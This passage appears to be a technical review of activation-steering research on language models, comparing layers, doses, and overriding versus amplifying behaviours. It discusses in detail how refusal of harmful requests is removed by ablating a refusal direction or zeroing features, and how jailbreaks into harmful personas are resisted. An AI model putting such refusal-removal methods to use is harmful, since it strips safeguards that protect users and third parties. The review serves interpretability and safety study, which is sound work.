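The last layer's vector works differently because it goes straight to the unembedding, with no later layer to process it. There it mostly raises the probability that the answer starts with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt without steering improved accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. A vector one layer earlier worked better. When Sinii and colleagues made it bypass the final layer, its effect dropped to about that of the last layer's vector, so even one layer of processing adds something. An override at the end of the model can only change token scores, which is enough if the first token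 determines the rest of the response.

Other measurements show steering effects growing with depth. In *One Model, Many Minds* (2026), the angle between the steered and unsteered states of the last token rises from about 12° at the steered layer to over 40° at the final one. This is compatible with the exponential decay in *Detecting the Disturbance*, because the angle includes changes in every direction and can grow while the original vector disappears. The angle also includes unintended changes, so a larger one does not necessarily mean stronger intended behavior.

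Training can teach a model to convert injected vectors into a signal it uses. In *Steering Awareness*, models trained to detect steering took the shifts from 18 concept vectors and, between layers 28 and 41, gradually turned them towards one shared direction. Ablating the five most important attention heads at any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%, so the conversion did not depend on a few heads.

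If the right steering direction changes with depth, each steered layer should have its own vector. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds a separate vector for each layer from the features active there, which is meant to stop the residual stream from returning to its unsteered course.

Models also differ in how much of a disturbance they remove. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, added typos and similar errors to prompts and compared the hidden states with those from clean text. By the final layer, Phi-3.5 had removed 34% to 60% of the initial difference and Gemma-2-9B 21% to 51%. Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B removed at most 5%, except when the errors were homophones, and the difference grew with depth instead. The growth was steeper in larger Qwen2.5 models. These disturbances came from prompt errors rather than steering vectors, but a finding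 about whether a steering push persists in one model family may well not hold in another.

### Changing the answer or what the model computes from

A steering push can survive to the output without later layers using it as information. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) distinguishes pushes that later layers use from pushes that only survive. It studies a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Each state includes a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves.

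At the token where the model had just written this bit, they edited a small part of the residual stream at layer 12 to encode the opposite value, leaving the written text unchanged. If later layers compute from the edited value, the model should apply the next move to it. It did so in 80% and 91% of cases in two versions of the task, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same rank. Changing the next move changed the prediction accordingly, so the edit had supplied a state rather than a fixed answer.

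In the first version, blocking one attention connection at layer 22 removed 94% of the effect, so editing the same token above layer 22 would presumably come too late. This limit should apply equally to both values of the bit, because it depends on when the model uses the information.

Ordinary steering did not work this way when Shih and colleagues tested it with function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B examples with shuffled answers, then used function vectors to try to restore the correct task. Qwen's task was changing verbs to the past tense, and Llama's was translating into Spanish. The table gives the gain in the correct answer's margin as a share of the gain from copying in correct activations at every remaining layer.

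| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation from a correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the function vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the function vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |

The full-strength vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Both natural-sized interventions failed, so the successful vectors were not simply recreating the state that a correct prompt produces at that layer. In Qwen, a vector of the same length for another task worked slightly better than the intended one. In Llama, the other directions had little effect or made the answer worse.

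They also added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it again later, leaving in place whatever the layers in between had computed from it. If those layers had turned it into a lasting change of task, the effect should have remained. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. The vectors apparently had to stay in the residual stream through most of the network for the effect to last.

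In this test, however, later layers may have partly canceled the vector before the experimenter subtracts it. If only 40% is left, subtracting the full vector leaves a push in the opposite direction at 60% of the original strength. Subtracting only what remains would avoid this.

### Comparing layers at a fair dose

Activations generally get larger with depth, so the same vector is a smaller relative change at a late layer than at an early one. If $\lVert h_\ell\rVert$ is the typical length of the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the relative size of a push is

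$$\rho_\ell = \frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert}.$$

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that the root-mean-square size of activations in OLMo-2 1B grows about eightfold, from 0.13 in early layers to 1.0 in late ones. A push of size 0.1 would therefore be 77% of an early activation but only 10% of a late one, which can distort a comparison between layers.

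Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to activations and found the level at which a probe's accuracy fell below 60%. Late layers seemed to tolerate 7 to 15 times as much noise as early layers, depending on the point in training. When the noise was scaled to the size of each layer's activations, the ratio fell to about 2. The remaining difference may not reflect robustness either, because scaling does not equalize how activations vary across dimensions. The probes read the activations at the same layer where the noise was added, so the experiment shows how scale affects comparisons between layers but does not test whether a steering push survives the later layers.

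With a fixed coefficient, this distortion alone could make overriding seem to require an early layer, because late pushes are relatively weaker.

Some recent studies scale their pushes to avoid this. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) sets the size of the push as a multiple of the average activation length at the edited positions. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) uses each layer's median length, which is meant to give a coefficient the same effective strength at every depth. But its code also reduces the push in proportion to depth, down to zero at layer 31, so equal coefficients still give weaker pushes in later layers.

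Scaling steering vectors to activation length also biases the comparison, by favoring late layers. If late activations are eight times as long as early ones, an equal relative push needs a vector eight times as long, and the part that the residual stream carries straight to the logits is also about eight times as large. Vectors of equal length remove this advantage but change the input to early layers more, relative to its size. Experimenters can avoid choosing between the two by testing a range of doses at every layer and reporting each dose relative to both the activations and the natural difference.

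Apart from scale, a late push can fail because the model makes little use of the positions being pushed. In the vision-language model studied in *Line of Sight* (2025), pushes of equal magnitude at the image positions had less effect in deeper layers. Deleting everything at those positions after layer 12 barely affected the coherence of the output, so the model had mostly stopped using them by then.

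### Steering approvals and denials separately

Most of these studies did not separate pushes towards the baseline behavior from pushes against it. Bigelow and colleagues steered towards an emotion whether or not the story already expressed it, and Sinii and colleagues trained every vector to improve accuracy. Shih and colleagues edited the hidden bit in both directions, but every edit flipped its current value and so was an attempted override.

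Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) used a design that could include both in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. They asked Gemma-3-12B to approve or deny mortgage applications that were identical except for a typically Black or typically White name. The model approved about 27% of applications in each group. The researchers then took the average difference in activations between the groups and added or subtracted it with a coefficient of up to 40.

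Moving activations towards the average for Black names turned approvals into denials. If the opposite push makes approval more likely, two of the four tests are overrides and two are amplifications.

| Application | Push towards | Expected effect | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White name, approved | Black names | Overrides approval | Almost all, at layers 18 to 24 |
| Black name, denied | White names | Overrides denial | Few |
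| White name, denied | Black names | Amplifies denial | Almost none |
| Black name, approved | White names | Amplifies approval | Almost none |

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the hidden bias is asymmetric. But they counted only changed decisions, and a push that strengthens a decision cannot change it, so the last two rows are weak evidence of how well amplification works. The first two rows show a difference between overriding approvals and overriding denials. Perhaps the denials had larger margins, because many applicants had low credit scores and so started well below the approval threshold. Reporting margins would distinguish this explanation from an asymmetric bias and show the effects of the amplifying pushes.

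The difference between the groups grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, but steering worked only in the middle layers of this 48-layer model. Most of the late growth came from larger activations, since the difference was about 1% of activation size at both layer 24 and layer 46. The strongest pushes were therefore about 40% of activation size at both layers, so a relatively weaker push cannot explain why steering failed at layer 46.

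When the researchers took the difference from layer 46 and injected it at layer 24, a coefficient of 10 reversed every approval in the sample of 32. They infer that the late difference still contains information relevant to the decision. However, the layer 46 vector is much longer than layer 24's own difference, so the same coefficient gives a stronger push. Giving both vectors the same length would show whether the late vector has a better direction or is simply larger.

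The responsive layers also varied between models. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering worked in later layers and mainly changed decisions for applicants with typically Black names. In Llama-3.1-8B, it disrupted the output so much that the two permitted answers together had less than half the probability. In Gemma, only the pushes against approval changed enough decisions to locate a good site, so the experiment can't show whether overriding a denial would need an earlier layer.

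## Steering a model towards and away from refusal

Researchers usually remove refusal by editing many layers and induce it by editing one. This difference goes back to a choice in the first study of the refusal direction, and later experiments have removed refusal by editing far fewer layers, so it may not support the idea that some overrides need edits at many layers rather than at an early one. In the later experiments, late edits seem better at removing a refusal than at producing one, which resembles the patching results. Almost none of these experiments test amplification.

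### The original edits

Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests and answered most of 100 harmless ones. Ablating the direction at every layer made them refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless ones.

Arditi and colleagues added the vector at the layer it came from, which was about a quarter of the way through the network in Llama-2 70B and over three quarters in Qwen 72B. These may not be the best layers for inducing refusal, because they chose the vector whose ablation across the whole network reduced refusal most, and only required that adding it make refusal more likely than not on harmless requests. Llama-3 70B barely met that requirement. Its log-odds of starting with a typical refusal token averaged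 0.13 after the addition, compared with 7.7 in Llama-3 8B. They also excluded vectors from the last fifth of the network, where a direction may represent only the first word of a refusal, so their results provide little evidence about late sites.

The two edits also differ in dose. Adding the vector is a dose of exactly +1. If $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests at the vector's own layer and position, a single ablation there moves the average harmful activation by a dose of

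$$-\frac{\hat{r}^\top\mu}{\hat{r}^\top\mu - \hat{r}^\top\nu}.$$

This dose equals −1 only if harmless activations have an average projection of zero onto $\hat{r}$. For example, if the average projections were 10 for harmful requests and 2 for harmless ones, the dose would be −1.25. If they were 6 and −2, it would be −0.75. Ablating at every layer also removes whatever later components write back along $\hat{r}$, which a single addition does not.

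### Whether removal needs every layer

Ablating the refusal direction everywhere makes sense if later components would otherwise write it back. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues looked at the eight attention heads that contribute most to this direction at the last token. On harmful requests, these heads mostly attend to the request, so deleting the direction at the last token in an early layer would not remove the information they use.

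But ablating at every layer and token position was partly a design choice. Arditi and colleagues' initial experiments had shown that adding a vector can also reduce refusal. Their measurements of how well the edited models predict text suggest that ablation does less unintended damage, which is a good reason to prefer it even if a narrower edit would also work. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) follows the same convention of ablating at every layer and token position.

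In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) ablated only in the middle third of the network, which is about 11 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing one direction there was enough to suppress refusals of harmful requests in that model and in Qwen2.5-3B, so ablating at every layer is unnecessary in at least these two models. The last third of the network also seems unable to rebuild the refusal by itself, since the refusals didn't come back.

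Their main question was how many directions it takes to control refusal. With $k$ directions as the rows of a matrix $V_k$, the two edits are

$$h' = h + V_k^\top\alpha_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad h' = (I - P_k)\,h,$$

where $\alpha_k$ holds one coefficient per direction and $P_k$ projects onto the space that the directions span. The first edit should induce refusal on harmless requests and the second should suppress it where the model would refuse. Wang and colleagues count only coherent responses as successes. They define the steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that controls the behavior reliably in both ways, with little gain from adding more.

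For refusals of harmful requests, this number was 1, so removing refusal took no more directions than inducing it. The layers still weren't matched, because Wang and colleagues added the directions at a single layer chosen by testing many.

They got a different result when they told the models to refuse everything and then asked harmless questions. Even five directions, taken from examples of refusing and cooperative replies, did not control these refusals reliably. In Llama, the benefit of adding directions leveled off after about three, while ablating them failed in all four test settings. In Qwen, ablation did change the refusals but also made the text less coherent. The directions that worked for harmful requests had little effect on these refusals. Removal can therefore fail because the experimenter has the wrong directions, and moving the edit to an earlier layer may not fix that.

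### Removing refusal at a single layer

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) tested removal at one layer at a time in Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They picked 250 features that respond to harmful requests and 250 that respond to self-reference (questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt says). The model normally refuses or deflects both kinds of request.

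Zeroing the harmful-content features at layer 20 lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 55%, while the rate on self-reference questions stayed at 100%. Zeroing the self-reference features lowered the refusal rate on those questions to 35% and on harmful requests only to 95%. Editing a single layer can therefore remove many but not all refusals.

They repeated this at two other layers and had a language model rate each response's compliance from 0 to 5. The table shows the average change in rating on the kind of question each group of features responds to.

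| Layer | Depth | Harmful-content features | Self-reference features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 21% | +0.05 | +0.35 |
| 20 | 48% | +0.85 | +0.20 |
| 31 | 74% | +0.75 | +0.20 |

For harmful requests, the early edit did almost nothing, and the late edit worked about as well as the middle one. If overrides had to come early, we would expect the opposite. The model may not yet represent the request as harmful by layer 9, or it may recompute this from information the ablation doesn't remove.

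Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the two groups of features have different depth profiles. The rise for harmful-content features is fairly convincing, but the self-reference results may be mostly noise. Each average covers at most 20 prompts, and at layer 20 the 95% interval for the self-reference features runs from −0.15 to +0.55. The edit was also less specific at layer 31, where zeroing the harmful-content features raised compliance on self-reference questions by 0.65, perhaps because late features relate more to how the model words a refusal.

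Inducing refusal at layer 20 was harder than removing it. Raising the harmful-content features to the level they usually reach on harmful requests made the model refuse 8 of 50 harmless questions, and doing the same with the self-reference features produced 7 refusals. Random features produced none in 150 attempts. With the same features at the same layer, trying to remove refusal changed 45% of outcomes and trying to induce it changed 16%, so removing refusal doesn't inherently need wider coverage. The comparison is rough, because zeroing a feature and raising it to a typical value may differ greatly in strength.

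### Pushing a refusal further

Khindkar and Povarova also ran something close to an amplification test. On self-reference questions that the model already declined, they added the difference between its mean activations on harmful and neutral prompts. Their coefficient is in units of the natural difference along that direction, so it is a dose in the sense used here.

At layer 20, a push with a dose of 2 raised the frequency of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 words or word pieces. With random pushes of the same size, the frequency was at most 2.2. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but it now described the questions as dangerous. Measuring only the refusal rate would have missed this effect, or even suggested that the push had slightly weakened refusal.

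Pushing at layers 25, 28 and 31 broke the text at lower doses than pushing at layer 20. At layer 31, a dose of 1.5 made every output degenerate. Amplifying late in the network therefore has a limit too, so a late override could fail for a reason that also affects amplification. This experiment used only 10 questions per dose and measured vocabulary rather than the margin for refusing, so it can't show whether the limit is stricter for overrides.

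### More layers or better vectors

*CircuitSteer* seems to provide the clearest evidence that removing refusal needs several layers. It steers Llama-3.1-8B away from refusal with coordinated vectors that use features from up to five layers, and compares them with an ordinary difference-of-means vector at one layer. The table gives results on 100 harmful requests. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under the model, and large increases often mean that steering has damaged the model.

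| Edit | Coefficient | Refusal rate | Median perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89% | 13.4 |
| Several layers | −1 | 78% | 8.6 |
| Several layers | −3 | 0% | 35.7 |
| One layer | −1 | 84% | 10.2 |
| One layer | −3 | 92% | 13.3 |
| One layer | −5 | 69% | 30.4 |

At a coefficient of −3, the coordinated edit removed every refusal and the single-layer edit removed none. Comparing the edits at equal coefficients is misleading, however, because their vectors have different lengths and one edit applies its vector several times. Perplexity provides a rough common measure of their strength. At similar perplexities of about 30 and 36, the two edits had refusal rates of 69% and 0%, so a difference in strength probably doesn't fully explain the results.

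A more serious confound is that the single-layer vector came from contrasting harmful with harmless prompts, while the coordinated vectors came from contrasting refusal with compliance on the same requests. The paper attributes the single-layer vector's failure largely to this difference, arguing that the vector captures the topic of a request more than the decision to refuse. A fairer test of breadth would apply one of the coordinated vectors at a single layer.

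*CircuitSteer* includes such a test for other behaviors, with mixed results. In Llama-3.1-8B, restricting the method to one middle layer reduced sycophancy more than the full version did (by 0.193 versus 0.128) and kept the text more fluent, while the two versions reduced toxicity equally. In Gemma-2-2B, however, the single-layer version gave no usable result on sycophancy. Applying ordinary difference-of-means vectors at all the layers the full method uses damaged the text without improving control. Extra layers are therefore not always necessary, nor are they sufficient by themselves, and their contribution to the refusal result remains unclear.

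### Late pushes towards refusal

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured how hard a model has to be pushed at different depths. They added one sparse autoencoder feature at a time and looked for the smallest coefficient $\alpha$ that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points,

$$\alpha^*(f) = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha, f) - B(0) \ge 0.10\},$$

where $B$ is the refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts. They tried coefficients up to 20.

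In Gemma-2-9B, 2 of 75 features (2.7%) failed to reach the threshold at layer 20, compared with 46 of 100 at layer 36. The failure rate also rose in the smaller Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, from 12% at layer 20 to 27% at layer 22. But no feature failed in Llama-3.1-8B at either layer 15 or layer 23, and the average coefficient needed rose only from 6.1 to 6.7.

Khan and colleagues describe these pushes as amplifying refusal-related features. But the refusal rate can rise above the baseline only if the model refuses prompts it would otherwise have answered, and each of those refusals is an override. If the push also strengthens existing refusals, the rate doesn't change. The study therefore suggests that overriding an answer with a refusal gets harder in Gemma's later layers, but it gives no evidence that amplifying a refusal remains easy there.

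The same problem affects *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They steered Gemma-2-2B towards refusing harmful requests at layer 10, and three methods raised the refusal rate from 94% to between 98.5% and 100%. They used 200 prompts, so the whole gain comes from about 12 that the model had answered before steering. They report that middle layers work best, but a refusal rate this close to its maximum can't measure how much steering strengthened the other 188 refusals. The log-odds that Arditi and colleagues used to choose their vectors could measure this.

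Steering strength may account for part of the depth trend. Khan and colleagues used the same coefficients at every layer, although the size of activations changes with depth. They estimate that these coefficients steered Gemma-2-2B about 2.5 times as strongly at layer 24, where the text broke down, as at layer 22. They recommend that future work calibrate the coefficient range for each layer. Within layer 20 of the larger model, features with many similar neighbors needed smaller coefficients (rank correlation −0.55), probably because adding one feature also steers in the directions of its neighbors, some of which promote refusal.

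Many of the features that failed to induce refusal at layer 36 substantially lowered the refusal rate with a coefficient of −20. This fits the idea that edits at late layers remove refusal more easily than they induce it, but such a large coefficient may have garbled the text. The study detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so garbled output counts as not refusing. At +20, this method agreed with an independent judge on only half of the responses.

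### Stopping an answer before producing a refusal

Liu and colleagues tested whether a single direction could replace the complete states they had copied between matched runs. For each pair $i$, they subtracted the answering run's activation from the refusing run's, and then averaged these differences over 256 pairs to get $\bar{s}$. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average direction accounted for 84% to 89% of the squared size of the differences, depending on the layer. To induce refusal, they edited the answering run:

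$$h_i^{\text{edit}} = h_i^{A} + \lambda\bar{s}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the dose.

At layer 16, a dose of 0.5 stopped the model from answering in every case, but explicit refusals only reached 84% at a dose of 2. This override has two thresholds, one for stopping the original behavior and a higher one for producing a particular replacement. The smaller dose succeeds if the experimenter counts missing answers but fails if they count refusals.

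Copying complete states at three positions in the same layer had restored refusal just as often, without exceeding the values the model naturally produces. The average direction apparently leaves out something that the refusing states contain, and adding the direction more strongly partly makes up for it.

Removing the direction from runs in which the model refused worked better in most models. The table shows results at representative layers. Before the direction was removed, the refusal rate was 100% and no answers were correct.

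| Model | Refusals after removal | Correct answers after removal | Effect of adding the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 100% | Refusals at high doses |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 100% | Full effect at layer 16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 50% | Full effect at layer 16 |
| Two Gemma 4 models | 0% | 100% | No explicit refusals |
| Qwen2.5-14B and 32B | 100% | 0% | None |

In Mistral-7B, adding the direction had its full effect at layer 16, the earliest layer tested, but was less reliable at later layers. This agrees with the patching experiments on free-form requests, where restoring refusal worked only at the earliest layer.

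The failure in the larger Qwen models is harder to interpret. The average direction still accounted for 72% to 91% of the squared differences between refusing and answering states, so a direction can describe how these states differ without controlling the behavior. But the edits may also have been too early in the network. Liu and colleagues used layers 16, 22 and 26 in every model. These are all in the second half of Qwen2.5-7B, but only 25% to 41% of the way through the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B. Copying complete states at those layers of the 32B model also had no effect, but when they copied states at layers 40 to 58, the correct letter got the higher logit every time.

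So in these models, a failed edit might need to be made at a later layer. Depth is unlikely to explain everything, because in Qwen2.5-14B the direction had no effect on the text even at layer 26, where copying a complete state restored the correct letter's lead. The type of refusal may also matter. Liu and colleagues' models refuse harmless questions because they are instructed to, and these refusals resemble the ones that Wang and colleagues could not control with five directions.

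## Steering personas and character traits

Character traits come in degrees, unlike refusal, which tends to be all or nothing. Researchers can push a trait up or down, which should make amplifying and overriding easier to compare. But most trait studies choose a layer by how much steering there raises the trait, or by the combined effect of steering in both directions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) is an exception and reports the two directions separately. In free-form answers, both worked best at about the same layer, although steering against the model's default seemed to lose its effect faster at later layers.

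### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced an automated way of making them in *Persona Vectors*, and Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, use the same procedure:

1. A language model reads a description of the trait. It writes five pairs of opposing system prompts, 40 questions likely to bring the trait out, and a rubric for scoring it from 0 to 100.
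2. The model under study answers half of the questions, both with prompts that encourage the trait and with prompts that discourage it.
3. The experimenter averages the residual stream over the tokens of each response, then subtracts the mean for the discouraging prompts from the mean for the encouraging ones.

This gives one vector per layer. Chen and colleagues steered at different layers and kept the most effective one. Adding the vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination strengthened those traits in ordinary chat models. Subtracting them weakened the traits in models that had acquired them through fine-tuning, with some side effects on general ability. Both tests are mostly overrides, since the ordinary models rarely act evil and the fine-tuned ones often do.

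Feng and colleagues made a vector for each end of the Big Five personality dimensions and added them to Qwen2.5-7B at layer 20 of 28. The coefficient multiplies the unscaled difference of means, so it is a dose in the sense used here. The table gives the average trait score for six of the ten traits.

| Trait | Dose −1 | No steering | Dose +1 | Dose +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
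| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Consistent | 27.2 | 51.1 | 69.2 | 79.5 |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Calmness and dependability hardly rose when Feng and colleagues added the vectors, but fell by 41 and 25 points when they subtracted them. Calmness could have risen by at most 3.9 points before reaching the top of the scale, so this comparison can't show whether a default is easier to weaken than to strengthen. Traits that start near the middle of the scale can move substantially either way, and the direction of the larger change varies by trait. Outgoingness rose by 40 points and fell by 22, while consistency (a preference for routine) rose by 18 and fell by 24.

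Self-interest rose by only 13 points at a dose of 2, even though it had room to rise further. Feng and colleagues attribute this to safety training, but the vector could also be weak. If the model hardly acts self-interested even when a prompt tells it to, the difference between the two sets of responses will be small, and so will the vector's effect.

The choice of vector also affects how well an override works. Adding the vector for carelessness at a dose of 1 raised the carelessness score from 2.8 to 83.8. Subtracting the vector for dependability, the opposite trait, still left dependability at 68.9. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different rubrics. Still, failing to override a default by subtraction doesn't mean the layer is wrong.

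### Natural, steerable and intractable traits

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits cover four areas: how a clinician talks to patients, general style and personality, teaching young children, and working as an agent. They steered at several layers with doses up to 2.5 and calculated each trait's average gain,

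$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\big(s_\ell(2.5) - s_\ell(0)\big),$$

where $s_\ell$ is the trait score out of 100 when steering at layer $\ell$, and $L$ is the set of layers tested. They then sorted the traits into three groups:

- A trait is natural if its score without steering is at least 70 and its gain is at most 10.
- It is steerable if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10, with the score tending to rise with dose in at least one layer.
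- It is intractable if it starts below 70 and gains at most 10, or if the procedure can't produce a usable vector.

| Area | Natural traits, Qwen3-8B | Mean gain | Natural traits, gpt-oss-20b | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 6 of 17 | 18.39 | 6 of 17 | 11.56 |
| Generic | 3 of 19 | 21.36 | 7 of 18 | 11.30 |
| Elementary teaching | 6 of 8 | 8.09 | 7 of 8 | 3.66 |
| Agentic | 9 of 9 | 3.78 | 9 of 9 | 2.42 |

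Both models showed all nine agentic traits, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, by default. Steering Qwen3-8B most increased exaggerated or undesirable traits, with hyperbole rising by 42 points and impoliteness by 41. Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mainly brings out departures from a model's defaults.

A trait that already scores above 70 has little room to rise, so the small gains on defaults do not show that defaults resist steering. Zeng and colleagues also ran no negative doses, so they did not test whether the defaults resist being weakened. Calmness and dependability in the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B would both fit the definition of "natural" at the doses tested there, yet both fell substantially under a negative dose.

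The label depends mostly on the starting score. Zeng and colleagues tried labeling a trait natural if its starting score was 70 or above, intractable if the model refused to produce examples, and steerable otherwise. These labels matched the full steering results for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. This makes it possible to audit a model without running steering experiments, but it also means that those experiments added little to the classification.

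Averaging the gain over layers hides where steering worked. At a dose of 1, the carelessness vector in Qwen2.5-7B raised the score by 82 points at layer 20 but by only 1 to 15 points at the other four layers tested, for an average of 23. A trait that responds at only one layer could therefore have a small average gain and be classed as intractable.

Some default traits fell when Zeng and colleagues tried to strengthen them, which a ceiling effect cannot explain. In gpt-oss-20b, humor fell 27 points and emotional containment, the ability to stay steady when a patient is upset, fell 15. A dose of 2.5 takes activations well beyond their normal range, so it may have damaged the responses. The study didn't include random vectors of the same length, which would help to check this. It also used gpt-oss-20b as the judge, including for that model's own responses.

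A trait can be called "intractable" because an experimenter failed to make a vector for it, even though the model might respond to one. gpt-oss-20b refused when prompted to act evil, so there were no evil responses to average. Zeng and colleagues made the vector from a fine-tuned version that complies more readily, then added it to the original model. At layer 14 and a dose of 2.5, the average evil score reached 61.6. Scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 44, and in some responses the model still reverted to refusing during its reasoning.

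### Steering two traits at once

Zeng and colleagues also added two vectors at once, each at a dose of 2.5, for all 171 pairs of generic traits in Qwen3-8B. They call a pair destructive if both traits score more than 20 points below the best scores they reached when steered alone. Forty pairs were destructive, and all of them combined two steerable traits.

| Pair | Number | Both stayed strong | One dominated | Both collapsed |
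|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |

This is better evidence that defaults are robust than the small gains are, because a trait with a high score has plenty of room to fall. However, only three of the 19 generic traits were defaults, so all 48 mixed pairs depend on those three. The experimenters also pushed each default up while pushing the other trait, so they never tested whether the default would withstand the other push alone.

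The collapses may happen because the combined steering is too strong, rather than because the traits conflict. Two of the destructive pairs were angry with evil and evil with sarcastic, which hardly contradict each other. The vectors in destructive pairs also pointed in more similar directions on average (cosine similarity 0.24) than those in the other pairs, which makes their sum longer. The difference in length is small, though, so this can't be the whole explanation. Testing the same pairs at half the strength would help distinguish the two explanations.

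### Holding a model to its default persona

Many of these defaults belong to the helpful assistant that chat models learn to play. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) represents this persona as a single direction, the mean activation when a model responds as its usual assistant minus the mean when it plays a wide range of other characters. Steering a model away from the assistant made it more likely to adopt other identities, and strong steering could produce mystical or theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant made the model harder to draw into harmful roles.

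A constant push affects every response, including those that need no correction. Lu and colleagues therefore also used activation capping, which acts only when the activation falls too far from the assistant end:

$$h' = h - v\,\min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0\big).$$

Here $v$ is the unit-length Assistant axis and $\tau$ is the lowest projection allowed. The edit raises any projection below $\tau$ to exactly $\tau$ and leaves higher ones unchanged. The capped layers were 46 to 53 of the 64 in Qwen3-32B and 56 to 71 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. On jailbreaks that ask the model to play a harmful character, capping cut harmful responses by roughly half, with little effect on capability test scores.

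A cap that holds a model to its default assistant persona is an override when it stops a jailbreak, because the model would otherwise play the harmful character. On an ordinary request, the cap mostly does nothing because the model already acts as the assistant. Pushing the model away from the assistant on such a request is also an override, so comparing the two interventions does not show how overriding differs from amplifying.

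Capping shows that some overrides can work between about 70% and 90% of the way through a network, at least when they cover 8 or 16 consecutive layers. It can't show whether returning a model to its default is easier than moving it away, because capping many layers and steering by a constant amount differ in how many layers they change and how much they change them.

### Layer sweeps

Several studies name a best layer for steering traits. The table shows which directions they used to choose it.

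| Study | Model | Best layers | Directions used to choose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 | Raising the trait only |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Most often 20 of 36 | Raising the trait only |
| Zeng and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | Most often 15 of 24 | Raising the trait only |
| *How Far Can You Steer?* | Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral | 11 to 16 of 32 | Both, added together |
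| *How Far Can You Steer?* | Qwen2.5-7B | 17 to 19 of 28 | Both, added together |
| Yang and colleagues | SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 | 12 to 15 of 32 or 36 | Both, added together, but also reported separately |

Feng and colleagues compared layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 at a dose of +1. Layer 20 had the highest average score, 71.4, followed by layer 15 with 56.9. Without carelessness, which accounts for nearly half of this gap, the averages would be 69.9 and 61.5. Layer 20 was best for eight of the ten traits. The exceptions were calmness and dependability, whose scores varied by less than half a point across the five layers because they were already near the top. The sweep therefore shows where a trait is easiest to introduce but gives almost no evidence about where a default is easiest to amplify. It includes no negative doses, so it can't show where a default is easiest to weaken either.

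*How Far Can You Steer?* covers seven behaviors, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. The effective layers form a narrow band in each model, and this band is later in Qwen2.5 than in the other models. The layer profiles add together the effects of raising and lowering a behavior, so they can't show whether the same band is effective for both.

The study reports negative and positive steering separately for free-form responses at the chosen layers, scored from 0 to 4. Sycophancy fell from 2.29 to 1.35 under negative steering and rose to 2.77 under positive steering. Refusal fell from 2.62 to 2.25 under negative steering and to 2.51 under positive steering. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 in both directions. A layer that works in both directions in multiple-choice tests may therefore work in only one in free text. We can't tell from these figures which direction is easier,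 because the steering coefficients were the largest useful ones within a limit on lost capability and could differ between directions.

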